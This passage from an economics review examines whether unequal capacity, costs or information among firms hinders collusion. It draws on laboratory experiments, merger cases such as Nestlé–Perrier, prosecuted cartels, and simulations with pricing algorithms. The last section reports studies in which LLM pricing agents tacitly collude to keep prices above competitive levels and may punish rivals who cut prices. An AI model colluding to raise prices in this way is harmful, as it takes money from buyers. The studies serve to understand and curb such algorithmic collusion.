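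On balance, groups with one strong player cooperated and earned as much as equal groups with the same average power. Nikiforakis and colleagues found that strong players contributed about as much as weak ones, punished more and earned more. In a 2007 draft, however, they reported that strong players contributed less. The evidence that strong players contributed about as much despite facing a weaker threat of punishment is therefore not very firm.

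All players in this game pay the same fee for a unit of punishment, so the strong player does the most harm for the money and is the natural punisher. In a price war, by contrast, the largest firm has to give up the most profit, and in the capacity model it may refuse to do so. Concentrating the power to punish in one member may therefore be harmless if that member can punish cheaply.

In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) used a two-player game, which makes it easier to see who is responding to whom. In each of 50 rounds, the players chose whether to cooperate. Each earned 1 if both cooperated and nothing if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player lost 2 and the other gained 3. Either player could then pay 1 to punish the other, which cost the target 1 if the punisher was weak and 4 if strong. The 120 participants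 each played the game once against their own type and once against the other type. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| | Against a weak partner | Against a strong partner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak player | 70% | 77% |
| Strong player | 78% | 84% |

Both types of player cooperated more when their partner could hurt them more. The temptation to cheat is the same in all four cases, so the drop from 84 to 78 per cent is a fairly direct measure of how facing a weak punisher affects a strong player's cooperation. The drop is in the direction the capacity model predicts, but it is small.

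Bone and colleagues found that players who had cheated were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated, and that punishing them as well brought no further benefit. In some circumstances, punishment made them more likely to cheat again and to retaliate. Players in the four-player game could not retaliate because they never learned who had punished them.

The players in this game could also stop cooperating as a punishment. In the no-deviation condition, C is 1, D is 3 and P is 0, so δ* is 0.67 without any fines. The players knew the game would last at least 20 rounds, so the threat to stop cooperating could be enough by itself. But in a group of four, a player who stops contributing hurts everyone, including those who have behaved well, so a punishment aimed at one person is more useful.

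People also punish when they gain nothing from it. Nikiforakis and colleagues cite experiments in which participants paid to punish free riders whom they would never meet again. Threats of such punishment would not be credible in the models of collusion, so human groups may be able to keep some agreements that the models rule out.

### Later experiments and small samples

There is little evidence on unequal capacity. Fonseca and Normann's 2013 paper has no markets with unequal capacities and takes two of its equal-capacity markets from the first experiment, so it is not a replication. Darai, Roux and Schneider (2019), in *Mergers, Mavericks, and Tacit Collusion*, let participants decide when to merge and with whom, and found that prices rose as the number of independent firms fell. But all the firms started out identical and without capacity limits.

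In their review of earlier work, Darai and colleagues single out only two merger experiments with unequal firms, Fonseca and Normann's and Davis and Holt's (1994). Davis and Holt moved capacity among five sellers so that the large ones could charge more than the competitive price and still find buyers. According to Gomez-Martinez, this affected prices more than cutting the number of sellers did. Inequality raised prices here, as the models predict when firms would not have colluded anyway.

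There is more evidence on unequal costs. Harrington and colleagues list four other studies, published or circulated between 1992 and 2012, in which firms with unequal costs charged lower prices than firms with equal costs. However, firms with unequal costs may also disagree about what to aim for, whereas firms with unequal capacities and equal costs all want the same price. Fonseca and Normann give the example of a 1992 experiment by Mason and colleagues, in which the most profitable arrangement for the pair would have required the less efficient firm to shut down.

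The samples are also smaller than the number of participants suggests, because players in the same market react to one another and each market therefore counts as a single observation. Fonseca and Normann had 24 markets. They estimated the effect of inequality at 12 points, with a margin of error from about 3 to 21. For the merger from 134-134-134 to 268-134, the range runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 21, so the lack of a significant effect does not show that such a merger is harmless. They also ran each type of duopoly in a single session, so anything unusual about that session would look like an effect of capacity.

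An average over a few markets can also hide very different outcomes. Among Harrington and colleagues' 12 equal pairs with price announcements, five consistently charged high, identical prices and five stayed near the competitive level. The average of 79.5 describes neither group, and it would have changed a good deal if a few more pairs had fallen into one group or the other.

Small experiments like these are best at showing the direction of an effect when only one feature of a market changes, and at exposing predictions that people clearly don't follow. They are a poor guide to the size of the effect in an industry. The participants were mostly students who earned the equivalent of $20 to $35 for an hour or two, had no experience of the market and faced no risk of prosecution. Harrington and colleagues call the step from students to managers precarious, and they cite airlines as a case where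 the two seem to differ. Airlines appear to have colluded through price announcements, although they differ from one another far more than the unequal pairs who failed to collude this way in the laboratory.

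## Evidence from mergers and prosecuted cartels

Merger files and cartel cases involve professional managers, large profits and the risk of prosecution, all of which are missing from laboratory experiments. But no experimenter assigns the firms' capacities, and the public record often omits them. Most of the evidence on unequal capacity in real industries is therefore indirect.

### Nestlé's takeover of Perrier

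In February 1992, Nestlé notified the European Commission of its bid for Perrier, the largest seller of bottled water in France. In 1991, Perrier sold 36 per cent of the country's 5.25 billion litres, BSN 23 per cent and Nestlé 17 per cent. Small local producers sold the rest.

Nestlé and Perrier together would have had 53 per cent of the market, enough to worry an authority looking for a single dominant firm. But Nestlé had also agreed to sell Volvic, one of Perrier's main springs, to BSN. The sale would have left the merged firm and BSN with about 38 per cent each.

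The Commission objected to that plan as well. It argued that the merger rules also cover firms that are jointly dominant, and that two similar firms able to monitor each other would easily coordinate their prices. Nestlé then offered to sell several brands and 3 billion litres of capacity to a new competitor. The Commission approved the takeover and the sale of Volvic on that condition.

Compte and colleagues calculated the threshold discount factor for each possible outcome. The Commission's decision kept the firms' capacities confidential, so the researchers estimated them from other details in the decision, ignoring the small producers. The table gives capacities as multiples of the market's size, and any capacity above 1 counts as 1. The gains and losses are in million litres a year. They are based on the same estimates and apply to the largest firm when the members share sales in proportion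 to relevant capacity.

| Outcome | Capacities | Gain from cheating | Loss per period of punishment | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | Perrier 2.6, Nestlé 0.34, BSN 0.34 | 2,140 | 1,460 | 0.59 |
| Merger, Volvic not sold | Nestlé 2.95, BSN 0.34 | 1,340 | 460 | 0.75 |
| Merger, Volvic sold to BSN | Nestlé 1.9, BSN 1.4 | 2,625 | 2,625 | 0.50 |
| Merger, Volvic sold, new third firm | Nestlé 1.3, BSN 1.4, new firm 0.57 | 3,210 | 2,040 | 0.61 |

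If Nestlé had kept Volvic, BSN, its only large rival, could have served about a third of the market. Nestlé could still have sold to the other two-thirds in a price war, so BSN could have done little to punish it for cheating. Selling Volvic to BSN raised BSN's capacity from 1.8 billion litres to 7.5 billion, enough to supply the whole country. Nestlé's gain from cheating roughly doubled, but its loss in each period of punishment rose almost sixfold. The sale therefore made collusion easier than any of the other outcomes would have.

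Nestlé and Perrier presented the sale as a way to avoid creating a dominant firm, but Compte and colleagues suggest that the companies may also have wanted it to make collusion easier.

The new third firm raised the threshold from 0.50 to 0.61, because each large firm now had more sales to take from rivals and fewer of its own to lose. The new threshold is about the same as before the merger and well below the 0.75 for a merger without any sale of assets. Compte and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the Commission did not choose a merger without a sale. It may have feared that Nestlé would challenge its new reading of the merger rules in court, or it may have counted the large firms without considering their capacities.

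The ranking does not depend on how one treats the small producers. If the market consists only of the 3.99 billion litres that the three large firms sold, the thresholds become 0.53, 0.69, 0.50 and 0.64, in the table's order. The ranking depends more on the assumption of constant shares. The table's figures of 0.50 and 0.61 hold for any kind of agreement, because in those two cases each firm's rivals can serve everyone. The other two are upper limits, and a more flexible agreement might lower either to just above 0.50. So in this model the Volvic sale alone was certainly the best outcome for collusion, but the accepted remedy may not have been better for collusion than a merger with no remedy.

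The calculation applies the theory without testing it. Compte and colleagues did not compare the thresholds with what the firms charged after the merger.

### Market power without collusion

*Unilateral versus coordinated effects* (Olczak, 2009) calculates the average price buyers would pay in each outcome if the firms did not collude. This price was 53% of the monopoly price before the merger and would have risen to 88% if Nestlé had kept Volvic. With either remedy it would have fallen to cost, because the largest firm's rivals could then serve the whole market. Buyers would therefore pay nearly the monopoly price in the outcome that Compte and colleagues rank as least favourable to collusion.

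Olczak then added unpredictable demand and hidden prices. With these additions, firms sometimes fight price wars even though nobody has cheated, as they do in the later model by Garrod and Olczak. Buyers benefit from these wars, most of all when the price without collusion is low.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the firms could have colluded without interruption before the merger if demand stayed within about 8 per cent of its average. If demand varied by more than 11 per cent, they could not have colluded at all. If Nestlé had kept Volvic, that limit would have fallen to about 6 per cent. But Olczak found that buyers would have done better without the merger once demand varied by more than 9 per cent, because the merged firm would have charged such high prices even without colluding.

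The accepted remedy is justified only if demand varies much more. With the new third firm in place, the three firms could collude without interruption as long as demand varied by less than 21 per cent. Buyers would be better off than under a merger with no remedy only if demand varied by more than 22 per cent. If Nestlé sold Volvic without creating a third firm, that threshold would be 66 per cent. The Commission's decision reported that demand grew by 8.5 per cent in 1990 and 0.9 per cent in 1991. Both figures are well below 22 per cent, although annual figures can hide larger unexpected changes within a year because bottled water sales depend on the weather.

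Olczak nevertheless concludes that the remedy deserves a more favourable view. A better argument for this than the size of the swings is that real firms may fail to collude, whereas the model assumes they collude whenever they can. Under the accepted remedy, buyers pay the monopoly price if the firms collude and a price equal to cost if they don't. Under a merger with no remedy, buyers pay at least 0.88 either way. If demand is steady, the remedy is better for buyers on average unless the chance of collusion exceeds 88 per cent.

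The Commission also banned the firms from disclosing the kind of information that had let them easily track one another's sales and prices. In Olczak's model, such a ban makes price wars more likely.

### How merger authorities treat equal firms

The Nestlé case was the first in which the Commission demanded a remedy to prevent tacit collusion. *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies and Olczak, 2008) describes how the Commission judged later cases. The merger guidelines in force at the time of the study directed it to consider how large and how equal the leading firms would be after a merger. It also worked through a checklist of other conditions, including barriers to entry, buyers' bargaining power, spare capacity and visible prices. *The ties that bind* (2018), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, calls the assessment of retaliation a key stage in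 these inquiries.

Market shares can be a poor guide to firms' power to retaliate, which is a separate question from how equal the firms are. Before the merger, Perrier had 47 per cent of the three large firms' sales but, on Compte and colleagues' estimates, at least 79 per cent of their capacity.

Authorities seldom bring cases against tacit collusion because it is usually legal, but when they review a merger they have to predict whether tacit collusion will follow. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, used these predictions to infer in what kinds of market the European Commission expected it. They found 62 merger reports, out of more than 2,400 from 1990 to 2004, that seriously discussed tacit collusion. The Commission intervened in 25 of these mergers, which covered 222 markets. It expected tacit collusion in 29 of the markets and dominance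 by a single firm in 89, and had no objection in the other 104.

The comparison is between markets affected by the same merger. If the Commission intervened in one of these markets, conditions such as entry barriers were probably similar in the others, so differences in its decisions should come mainly from differences in market shares. A statistical model using only the two largest firms' combined share and the ratio between their shares correctly predicted 79 per cent of the decisions.

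The Commission expected tacit collusion almost exclusively where two firms of similar size would hold most of the market. If the largest firm would have 45 per cent of the market after the merger, the model predicts an objection based on tacit collusion when the second firm is large and on single-firm dominance when it is small. The model predicts no objection when the second firm is of intermediate size, because that firm is large enough to restrain the leader but too different in size to collude with it.

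Such findings almost disappeared after the European Union revised its merger rules in 2004. Davies and Olczak examined 13 mergers up to mid-2007 that met the same criteria and covered 274 markets. The Commission cited tacit collusion as a reason to intervene in only two of those markets, and in both it was also concerned about the merged firm's own market power.

These decisions are evidence of what officials believed. They fit the laboratory results, in which players who could not talk rarely colluded unless there were only two of them, and colluded less successfully when they were unequal. But officials who had learned the standard theory would have made the same decisions even if it were false.

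### Prosecuted cartels are larger and less equal

Davies and Olczak then looked at 41 cartels that the Commission prosecuted between 1990 and 2006. The average cartel had six members and the median had five. In earlier American samples, the median ranged from six to ten.

The cartel members were often very unequal in size. Davies and Olczak asked how the Commission would have classified each cartel if a merger had produced the same market shares. Only five of the 41 cartels looked like the pairs of similar firms that the Commission associated with tacit collusion. Eleven had one dominant member, typically with about half of the cartel's sales, while the next largest had 20 per cent or less. The other 25 would not have raised concerns about either tacit collusion or dominance, because no member was large enough.

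This contradicts the simple model, in which every firm can serve the whole market and six firms need a discount factor of 0.83. It also seems to contradict the idea that unequal firms find collusion hard, but the capacity model makes a different prediction. If capacity is tight and members share sales in proportion to it, the threshold discount factor equals the largest member's share of the cartel's sales. If that member has half of the sales, the threshold is 0.50, the same as for two equal firms. In most of the 25 cartels without a large member, the biggest had at most about 40 per cent, so the threshold would be about 0.40 or less.

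These cartels are therefore consistent with the model but do not confirm it. Davies and Olczak had data on sales but not capacity, and sales may reflect what the cartel members agreed. If the members had ample capacity, the thresholds would be higher than their market shares suggest.

### Why cartels can include unequal firms

Unlike firms that collude tacitly, cartel members talk to each other. In the laboratory, chat helped pairs with unequal capacities settle on a price and divide the market. But talking does not increase a small firm's capacity, so it cannot by itself strengthen a weak threat of punishment.

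Members who talk can also arrange compensation. For example, a member that has sold more than its quota might buy from one that has sold less. Such payments cost less than a price war, which the punishers would also have to bear, so they can help when a large firm is unwilling to punish a small one.

Demands for compensation do less to deter the largest firm, because it can refuse to pay. In the market with capacities of 60, 40 and 30, a permanent price war costs the largest firm about 16 per period. With a discount factor of 0.5, avoiding that war is worth about 32 to the firm when the other members demand compensation, so it will pay at most 32. If the threat of a permanent war would not have deterred it from cheating, a demand for payment will not either. Compensation changes who bears the cost of enforcement, but the weak members' capacity still limits how much they can extract.

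Partial membership explains little of the inequality that Davies and Olczak found. If small firms stay outside a cartel, its members should be more alike than the firms in the whole market. But Davies and Olczak measured each member's share of the cartel's own sales and still found many very unequal cartels. The median cartel also covered about 90 per cent of its market, although seven covered less than 70 per cent.

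The sample could also be misleading, because it contains only cartels that authorities caught. Two similar firms may be less likely to be caught than a cartel of ten, because they can collude with fewer meetings and fewer people who might confess. The legal scholar Richard Posner raised this possibility in 1970. Garrod and Olczak (2016), in *Collusion, Firm Numbers and Asymmetries Revisited*, reply that studies of legal cartels, which had no reason to hide, also conflict with the conventional view that cartels need a few similar firms. Detection bias probably distorts the proportions of different kinds of cartel in the sample, but it cannot explain how the large and unequal ones managed to collude.

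Some cartels may have many members because they succeeded. Davies and Olczak note that a cartel's high prices can keep firms in business that would otherwise have failed.

### When a cartel is worth the risk

Small groups of equal firms may be rare among prosecuted cartels because they have less need to break the law. Garrod and Olczak develop this explanation by adding illegal communication to their model of hidden price cuts. Firms can either collude tacitly and occasionally fight price wars by mistake, or form a cartel and share their sales figures. Sharing the figures lets them always tell weak demand from cheating, so they never fight a war by mistake, but the authorities may catch and fine them in each period.

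The firms prefer a cartel if the fine they expect in each period is smaller than the profit they would otherwise lose to mistaken price wars. The next table applies this condition to the earlier markets, with 130 units of capacity and between 100 and 110 buyers. The last column gives the largest expected fine the firms would accept to avoid these wars, as a share of the cartel's revenue.

| Capacities | δ* for tacit collusion | δ* for a cartel, before fines | Average price with tacit collusion | Largest acceptable fine |
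|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43.3, 43.3, 43.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 50, 40, 40 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 3% |
| 50, 50, 30 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 16% |
| 60, 40, 30 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 16% |
| 70, 30, 30 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 16% |

Equal firms in this market gain nothing from a cartel, because each can already detect every price cut from its own sales. The 60-40-30 firms gain 16 per cent. If the authorities catch a cartel in one period out of ten on average, a fine would have to exceed 1.6 times a period's revenue to deter the 60-40-30 firms.

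If the firms are patient enough to collude tacitly, the gain from forming a cartel depends on the smallest firm's size, not the largest firm's. The same is true of the rate of false alarms. With a discount factor of 0.6, the 60-40-30 firms cannot collude tacitly, but they can still form a cartel if the expected fine is small. They would otherwise compete at an average price of 0.72, so a cartel gains them 28 per cent.

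Unequal capacity still makes the cartel itself harder to sustain. Without fines, its threshold is L/(L + R), the same as when everyone can see prices. Fines raise the threshold because a member that cheats can also report the cartel and escape its own fine. An expected fine of 5 per cent of revenue raises the 60-40-30 threshold from 0.46 to 0.56. Garrod and Olczak's explanation is therefore about which form of collusion unequal firms choose. Inequality narrows the range of conditions in which a cartel forms if it comes from a larger leader, but can widen that range if it comes from a smaller minor member.

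This could explain why only five of the 41 prosecuted cartels looked like candidates for tacit collusion. (Garrod and Olczak give the proportion as 5 per cent, but five of 41 is 12 per cent.) But it does not explain why those five took the legal risk. Davies and Olczak suggest that some cartels may form after tacit collusion has broken down, and they cite Harrington's evidence that prices tend to fall before a cartel begins.

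If the explanation is right, authorities that search for cartels in markets with a few equal firms would find markets where firms can already charge high prices legally, and overlook those where an illegal agreement raises prices the most. Fines based on revenue have a similar weakness. Every cartel in the table has the same revenue and so would face the same fine, but a fine that deters the 50-40-40 firms, who would raise the average price by only 3 per cent of the monopoly price, may not deter the 60-40-30 firms. Garrod and Olczak therefore favour fines based on how much the cartel raised the price.

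### Salt and vitamins

A direct test of enforcement has to compare what colluding firms could gain by cheating with what they would lose afterward. *Collusive Equilibrium in the Great Salt Duopoly* (Rees, 1993) tested the theory on the British white salt market, using data from a Monopolies and Mergers Commission report. Two producers with limited capacity set prices for an identical product, so the market closely resembled the models.

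Rees found that models of a one-off contest did not fit the data, but could readily explain the collusion with threats of the kind studied by the economist Dilip Abreu, in which each firm has its own prescribed punishment. The two salt producers therefore appear to have been able to punish each other enough to deter cheating.

The data did not support the idea that the two firms simply maximized their joint profit, which could have left one of them better off cheating. But data from one pair of firms cannot show how the firms would have behaved if one had owned less capacity.

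Igami and Sugaya (2022), in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, used evidence from American courts and European agencies to estimate whether members of the international vitamin cartels of the 1990s did better by colluding or by cheating. They found that the incentive to collude was probably negative for members of the vitamin C cartel by the time it collapsed in 1995. The incentive stayed clearly positive in the cartels for vitamin A, vitamin E and beta carotene until the authorities prosecuted them in 1999.

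The vitamin C cartel had weakened because new producers entered the market while demand was falling, according to *Collusion Course*, an account of the research from Sugaya's business school, Stanford GSB. The other three cartels faced neither change, and Igami and Sugaya concluded that the vitamin C cartel might have survived either one alone.

Under Bos and Harrington's condition for partial cartels, a cartel that could survive either of two changes alone can fail when both happen. Suppose the members have 80 units of capacity and a discount factor of 0.8. They can raise the price above cost only if the outsiders' capacity is at least 16 units smaller than the market. If the market is 100 units and the outsiders have 60, the gap is 40 units, so the cartel can raise the price. It still can if the outsiders grow to 75 units (a gap of 25) or the market shrinks to 80 (a gap of 20). If both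 happen, the gap is only 5 units and the cartel fails.

This failure differs from the one that unequal capacity causes. A member of the vitamin C cartel may have had little to fear from punishment because its future profits from colluding were shrinking anyway, even if the other members could still have started a damaging price war. In the no-deviation condition, its collusive profit fell toward its punishment profit. Unequal capacity also leaves a large firm with less to lose, but it does so by raising the firm's punishment profit toward its collusive profit, because the firm can still sell to buyers its rivals cannot serve.

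Igami and Sugaya also simulated the effect of mergers. The German company BASF merged its vitamin business with that of a Japanese pharmaceutical company in 2001, and the simulation suggests that the vitamin C cartel might have survived if this merger had happened a few years earlier. The comparison of the four cartels supports the theory's central claim that agreements last only while members gain by keeping them. It is less informative about capacity, because only one cartel collapsed by itself, and that cartel differed from the others in both entry and demand.

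Cartel members can also collude on capacity itself. CCLE, a competition research centre at Stellenbosch University, describes a 2026 article by Thomas Fagart and Willem Boshoff on cartels that restrict capacity instead of fixing prices, for example by closing blast furnaces or agreeing not to add airline seats. In such industries, observed capacities may be a result of collusion, so economists cannot simply treat them as the reason it succeeded. Fagart and Boshoff also show that the missing capacity can keep prices high long after the cartel has ended, even without further collusion.

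## Experiments with pricing algorithms and language-model agents

In a simulated market, researchers can give each firm any capacity and rerun the simulation with one thing changed. They have used two kinds of software to set the firms' prices. A Q-learning agent starts with no knowledge of the market and keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table with the profit it earns. A language-model (LLM) agent is a general-purpose text model that reads a description of the market and its price history, then replies with its next price.

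In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that Q-learning agents can learn to collude. The agents set prices for hundreds of thousands of periods without communicating, and typically settled somewhat below the monopoly price. If one agent cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time, then prices gradually recovered. Calvano and colleagues report the same pattern when the firms differ in cost or demand.

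Most later studies copied their market. In its two-firm version, the products are imperfect substitutes that cost 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Neither firm has a capacity limit, so neither can run out of goods in a price war. Each has some protection from a rival's low price because some buyers prefer its product. By the demand formula, a firm whose rival sells at cost can still earn about a fifth of what it would earn if both charged the monopoly price. This protection is the same for both firms, whereas in the capacity model the largest firm has the most. Studies that use this market can therefore test other kinds of inequality, but not the capacity result.

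### Unequal patience, data and model size

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, paired LLM agents that differed in one respect at a time. Most agents used a 32-billion-parameter (32B) version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. In each round, an agent normally saw its own past prices, sales and profits, its rival's past prices, and the plan it had written the round before. It did not see the demand formula. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

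Keppo and colleagues ran each condition ten times with DeepSeek and five times with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model from OpenAI. They told "patient" agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and "myopic" agents to use zero. The percentages compare each average price with the competitive price.

| Pair | DeepSeek price | Above competitive | GPT-5-mini price | Above competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
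| Both patient, same data | 1.80 | 22% | 2.31 | 57% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 2.00 | 36% |
| One cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 2.09 | 42% |
| 32B model against 14B model | 1.78 | 21% | – | – |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | 0% | 1.05 | −29% |

Unequal data access is the closest of these to weak retaliation power. Keppo and colleagues include it in the no-deviation condition as ρ, the probability that the rival notices a price cut:

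δ* = gain / (gain + ρ × loss).

A firm that cheats should expect a smaller loss if its rival misses most price cuts, just as it should if the rival can do little damage. If two firms can each serve all 100 buyers and one notices only one price cut in five, the threshold for the other rises from 0.50 to 0.83. Cutting the rival's capacity to 60 units instead, with the buyers still split evenly, has the same effect.

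The agents behaved roughly as this predicts. In a run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the agent without price data stayed at 1.60. The other agent tried a higher price, got no response, and settled at 1.55, just below its rival's price. It could undercut without being punished, but it earned less than it would have if both had charged 1.80.

However, the agent without price data could still see its own sales. Demand was steady, so a rival's cut from 1.60 to 1.55 would have reduced the agent's share of buyers from about 45 to 41 per cent. The firms in Garrod and Olczak's model detect cheating from this kind of evidence, but the agent apparently failed to use it. The experiment also had no pair in which both agents lacked price data, so the lower price may reflect less information overall rather than inequality between the agents.

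Model size is different because it does not change how much one agent can hurt the other. The 32B and 14B agents both saw all the prices and could serve every buyer. Together they reached almost the same price as two 32B agents, but took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. Keppo and colleagues think the larger model became a price leader and the smaller one learned to follow. In their example, the larger model ended up at about 1.75 and the smaller at about 1.80, which would give the larger one about 15 per cent more profit. The smaller model stayed at the higher price despite earning less, so punishment may not have kept prices high.

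The patience result also has an explanation that does not involve collusion. In theory, one myopic firm is enough to bring prices down to the competitive level, but the mixed pair's prices settled about halfway between those of two patient agents and those of two myopic ones. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient agent charged about 1.65. A rival that cared only about current profit would do best to charge about 1.55, and the myopic agent charged 1.60. The myopic agent could profit from its partner's high price without any agreement.

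GPT-5-mini's prices fell in the same conditions, but its profits probably rose. The equal pair, made up of two patient agents, charged far more than the monopoly price and lost so many buyers that, by the demand formula, each agent earned only about 7 per cent more than under competition. At the average prices of the two unequal pairs, each agent would earn 40 to 50 per cent more than under competition. If the equal pair was colluding, it set prices too high to gain much from it, and inequality moved prices closer to the most profitable level.

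Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of DeepSeek agents. Three agents charged 2.00 and four charged 1.63. With five, prices had not settled after 1,000 rounds, when the lowest price averaged 1.51. They report this as 3 per cent above the competitive price, but they use the competitive price for two firms. With five firms the competitive price is about 1.31, so 1.51 is about 15 per cent above it. When an LLM agent faced a Q-learning agent, prices never settled and ended 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level.

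These levels depend heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, pairs of GPT-4 agents charged more than the competitive price under two different prompts. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same prompts. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs under the prompt that stressed long-run profitability, but in only 29 per cent under the prompt that pointed out that lower prices can increase sales. Comparisons between conditions in one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

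### Unequal costs and unequal memory

Two groups of researchers have questioned whether inequality hinders collusion among algorithms. Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learning agents choose quantities. Both agents could make up to 45 units, nearly the whole competitive output of 48, so neither was much more limited than the other. The researchers moved the agents' unit costs apart in six steps, from 19 each to 1 and 37, while keeping competitive output at 48, and ran 1,000 simulations at each step.

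The agents' total output stayed around 40 units, well below the competitive level, and rose slightly as costs diverged, so buyers paid slightly less. Martin and colleagues conclude that unequal markets were relatively more collusive, because output was above the monopoly level when costs were equal and below it when they were very unequal. That change comes mainly from the monopoly level, which rises from 36 to 45 units over the same range because a monopolist would use only the cheaper firm.

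Inequality also seems to have weakened collusion when profits are compared with the competitive level. With equal costs, the agents earned about 1,275 in total, which is 85 per cent of the way from the competitive profit of 1,152 to the monopoly profit of 1,296. With the most unequal costs, they earned about 1,800, the same as under competition, although a monopolist would have earned 2,025. Whether inequality helped collusion here therefore depends on the benchmark.

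The agents divided their profits in a way that fits the capacity model surprisingly well. Martin and colleagues found that both firms' profits exceeded a common baseline by roughly the same proportion. Compte and colleagues assumed something similar when they required every firm to lose the same fraction of its profit in a price war. Agents with no memory of past output could not punish anyone, and they produced close to the competitive amount.

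The other challenge comes from a 2026 paper by Siegieda and Zawisza on agents with unequal memory. Siegieda's *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* examines the same three set-ups more closely. In each, two Q-learning agents take turns setting a price in steps of one-sixth. Their products are identical and cost nothing to make, and the agent with the lower price serves every buyer. In the first set-up, each agent remembers its rival's last price. In the second, one agent remembers nothing. In the third, one agent also remembers its own last price. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 runs that ended at each price.

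| Outcome | Equal memory | One has no memory | One has extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| 1/3 | 42% | 16% | 41% |
| 1/2 (monopoly price) | 25% | 8% | 51% |
| 2/3 | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Price cycles | 30% | 0% | 5% |
| Average price | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion and raises prices. Prices did become more stable in both unequal set-ups, but they rose only when one agent had extra memory. When one agent had no memory, the average price fell by almost half. (The text of the paper ranks prices in that set-up above those with equal memory, but its tables show the opposite.)

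The most common outcome in that set-up, a price of one-sixth, needs no collusion, because the only way to undercut it is to charge zero, which earns nothing. An agent with no memory cannot respond to a price cut, so its rival risks little by undercutting it. An agent with extra memory can still punish a price cut, and prices stayed high in that case. Overall, the results support the idea that collusion weakens when one member cannot retaliate, and that other differences matter less.

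In about a quarter of the runs with a memoryless agent, however, prices settled at one-third or higher. In runs where both agents charged one-half, the agent with memory could have raised its profit by more than three-quarters, at least for a while, by dropping its price to one-third, but it had not learned to do so. High prices can therefore persist because an agent has not learned to make a profitable price cut, rather than because punishment deters it.

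### Agents that change prices at different times

A price cut is also more attractive if the rival responds slowly or cannot see it clearly. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let two Q-learning agents change their prices at random times and varied how often both did so simultaneously, from never to always.

Collusion remained strong even when the agents never reset their prices at the same time, provided each saw its rival's current price whenever it reset its own. When each saw only its rival's average price since its own last change, collusion was strong only if they usually reset their prices at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues looked for punishment by forcing price cuts and comparing the reactions with those of untrained agents. They found hardly any systematic punishment when the agents saw only averages and reset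 their prices at different times.

Agents that saw no prices colluded only when they changed prices at the same time. They could not punish each other, but they tended to drift back to high prices together. When they changed prices at different times, the first to raise its price faced a rival still charging a low one, so the high price did not last. Both agents changed prices equally often on average, so the study did not test a fast agent against a slow one.

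### Agents with limited stock

A few experiments limit what agents can sell. Martin and colleagues mention one by Abada and Lambin, in which Q-learning agents operate electricity storage. Prices exceeded the competitive level, and the researchers included unequal storage capacity as a robustness check but did not systematically vary the degree of inequality. Conjeaud and colleagues report that Abada and Lambin attribute such high prices to agents exploring too little. If so, a rival's storage capacity might not matter much.

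*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) came closer to testing unequal capacity. Its agents are like two airlines selling seats on the same route over 20 periods before departure. In the main version, each has 8,800 seats, or 440 per period. At the monopoly price each would sell 365 per period, so each has seats to spare. Instead of tables, the agents use neural networks trained with PPO or DQN, two standard methods.

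In one test, Friedrich and colleagues cut one airline's stock to 400 seats per period. The PPO agents colluded about as much as they had with equal stocks, scoring 0.44 compared with 0.43 on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly. The agent with fewer seats charged more than it had before. The researchers conclude that small differences in stock do not prevent collusion.

The capacity model would not predict much change either. If the airlines shared passengers in proportion to capacity, its formula would give a threshold of 0.52 instead of 0.50. PPO agents were also a poor choice for testing retaliation, because when Friedrich and colleagues forced one to cut its price, the other did not punish it strongly.

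A stock of seats also differs from the capacity in the models because it gets used up. A factory can run at full capacity in every period of a price war, but an airline that sells seats cheaply has fewer left for later. A small airline can sell far more than its average of 440 seats per period early on, so it can punish hard for a while and then run out.

Friedrich and colleagues also varied both stocks together. Smaller stocks made the agents more competitive, while DQN agents with unlimited seats colluded more and reacted more strongly to a forced price cut. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that when seats are scarce, the competitive price is close to the monopoly price, and agents find it harder to learn to raise prices together within that narrow range. The results would also make sense if spare seats strengthen the threat of punishment.

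### Whether the agents punish

The power to retaliate matters only if agents use it. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether they do, mostly with LLM agents. They copied a running market together with the agents' histories, notes and future random draws. In the copy, they forced one agent to cut its price for one period, usually by 10 per cent or to its most profitable level. They then let both versions continue and compared the rival's prices in the two.

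For example, suppose both agents charge 1.81 and the researchers force one down to 1.63. If the other also drops to 1.63 in the next period, its response is 1.0 per unit of the cut. Even without collusion, a firm that maximises only its current profit would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit of the cut, depending on the prices. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment if it is larger than that and the cut is unprofitable.

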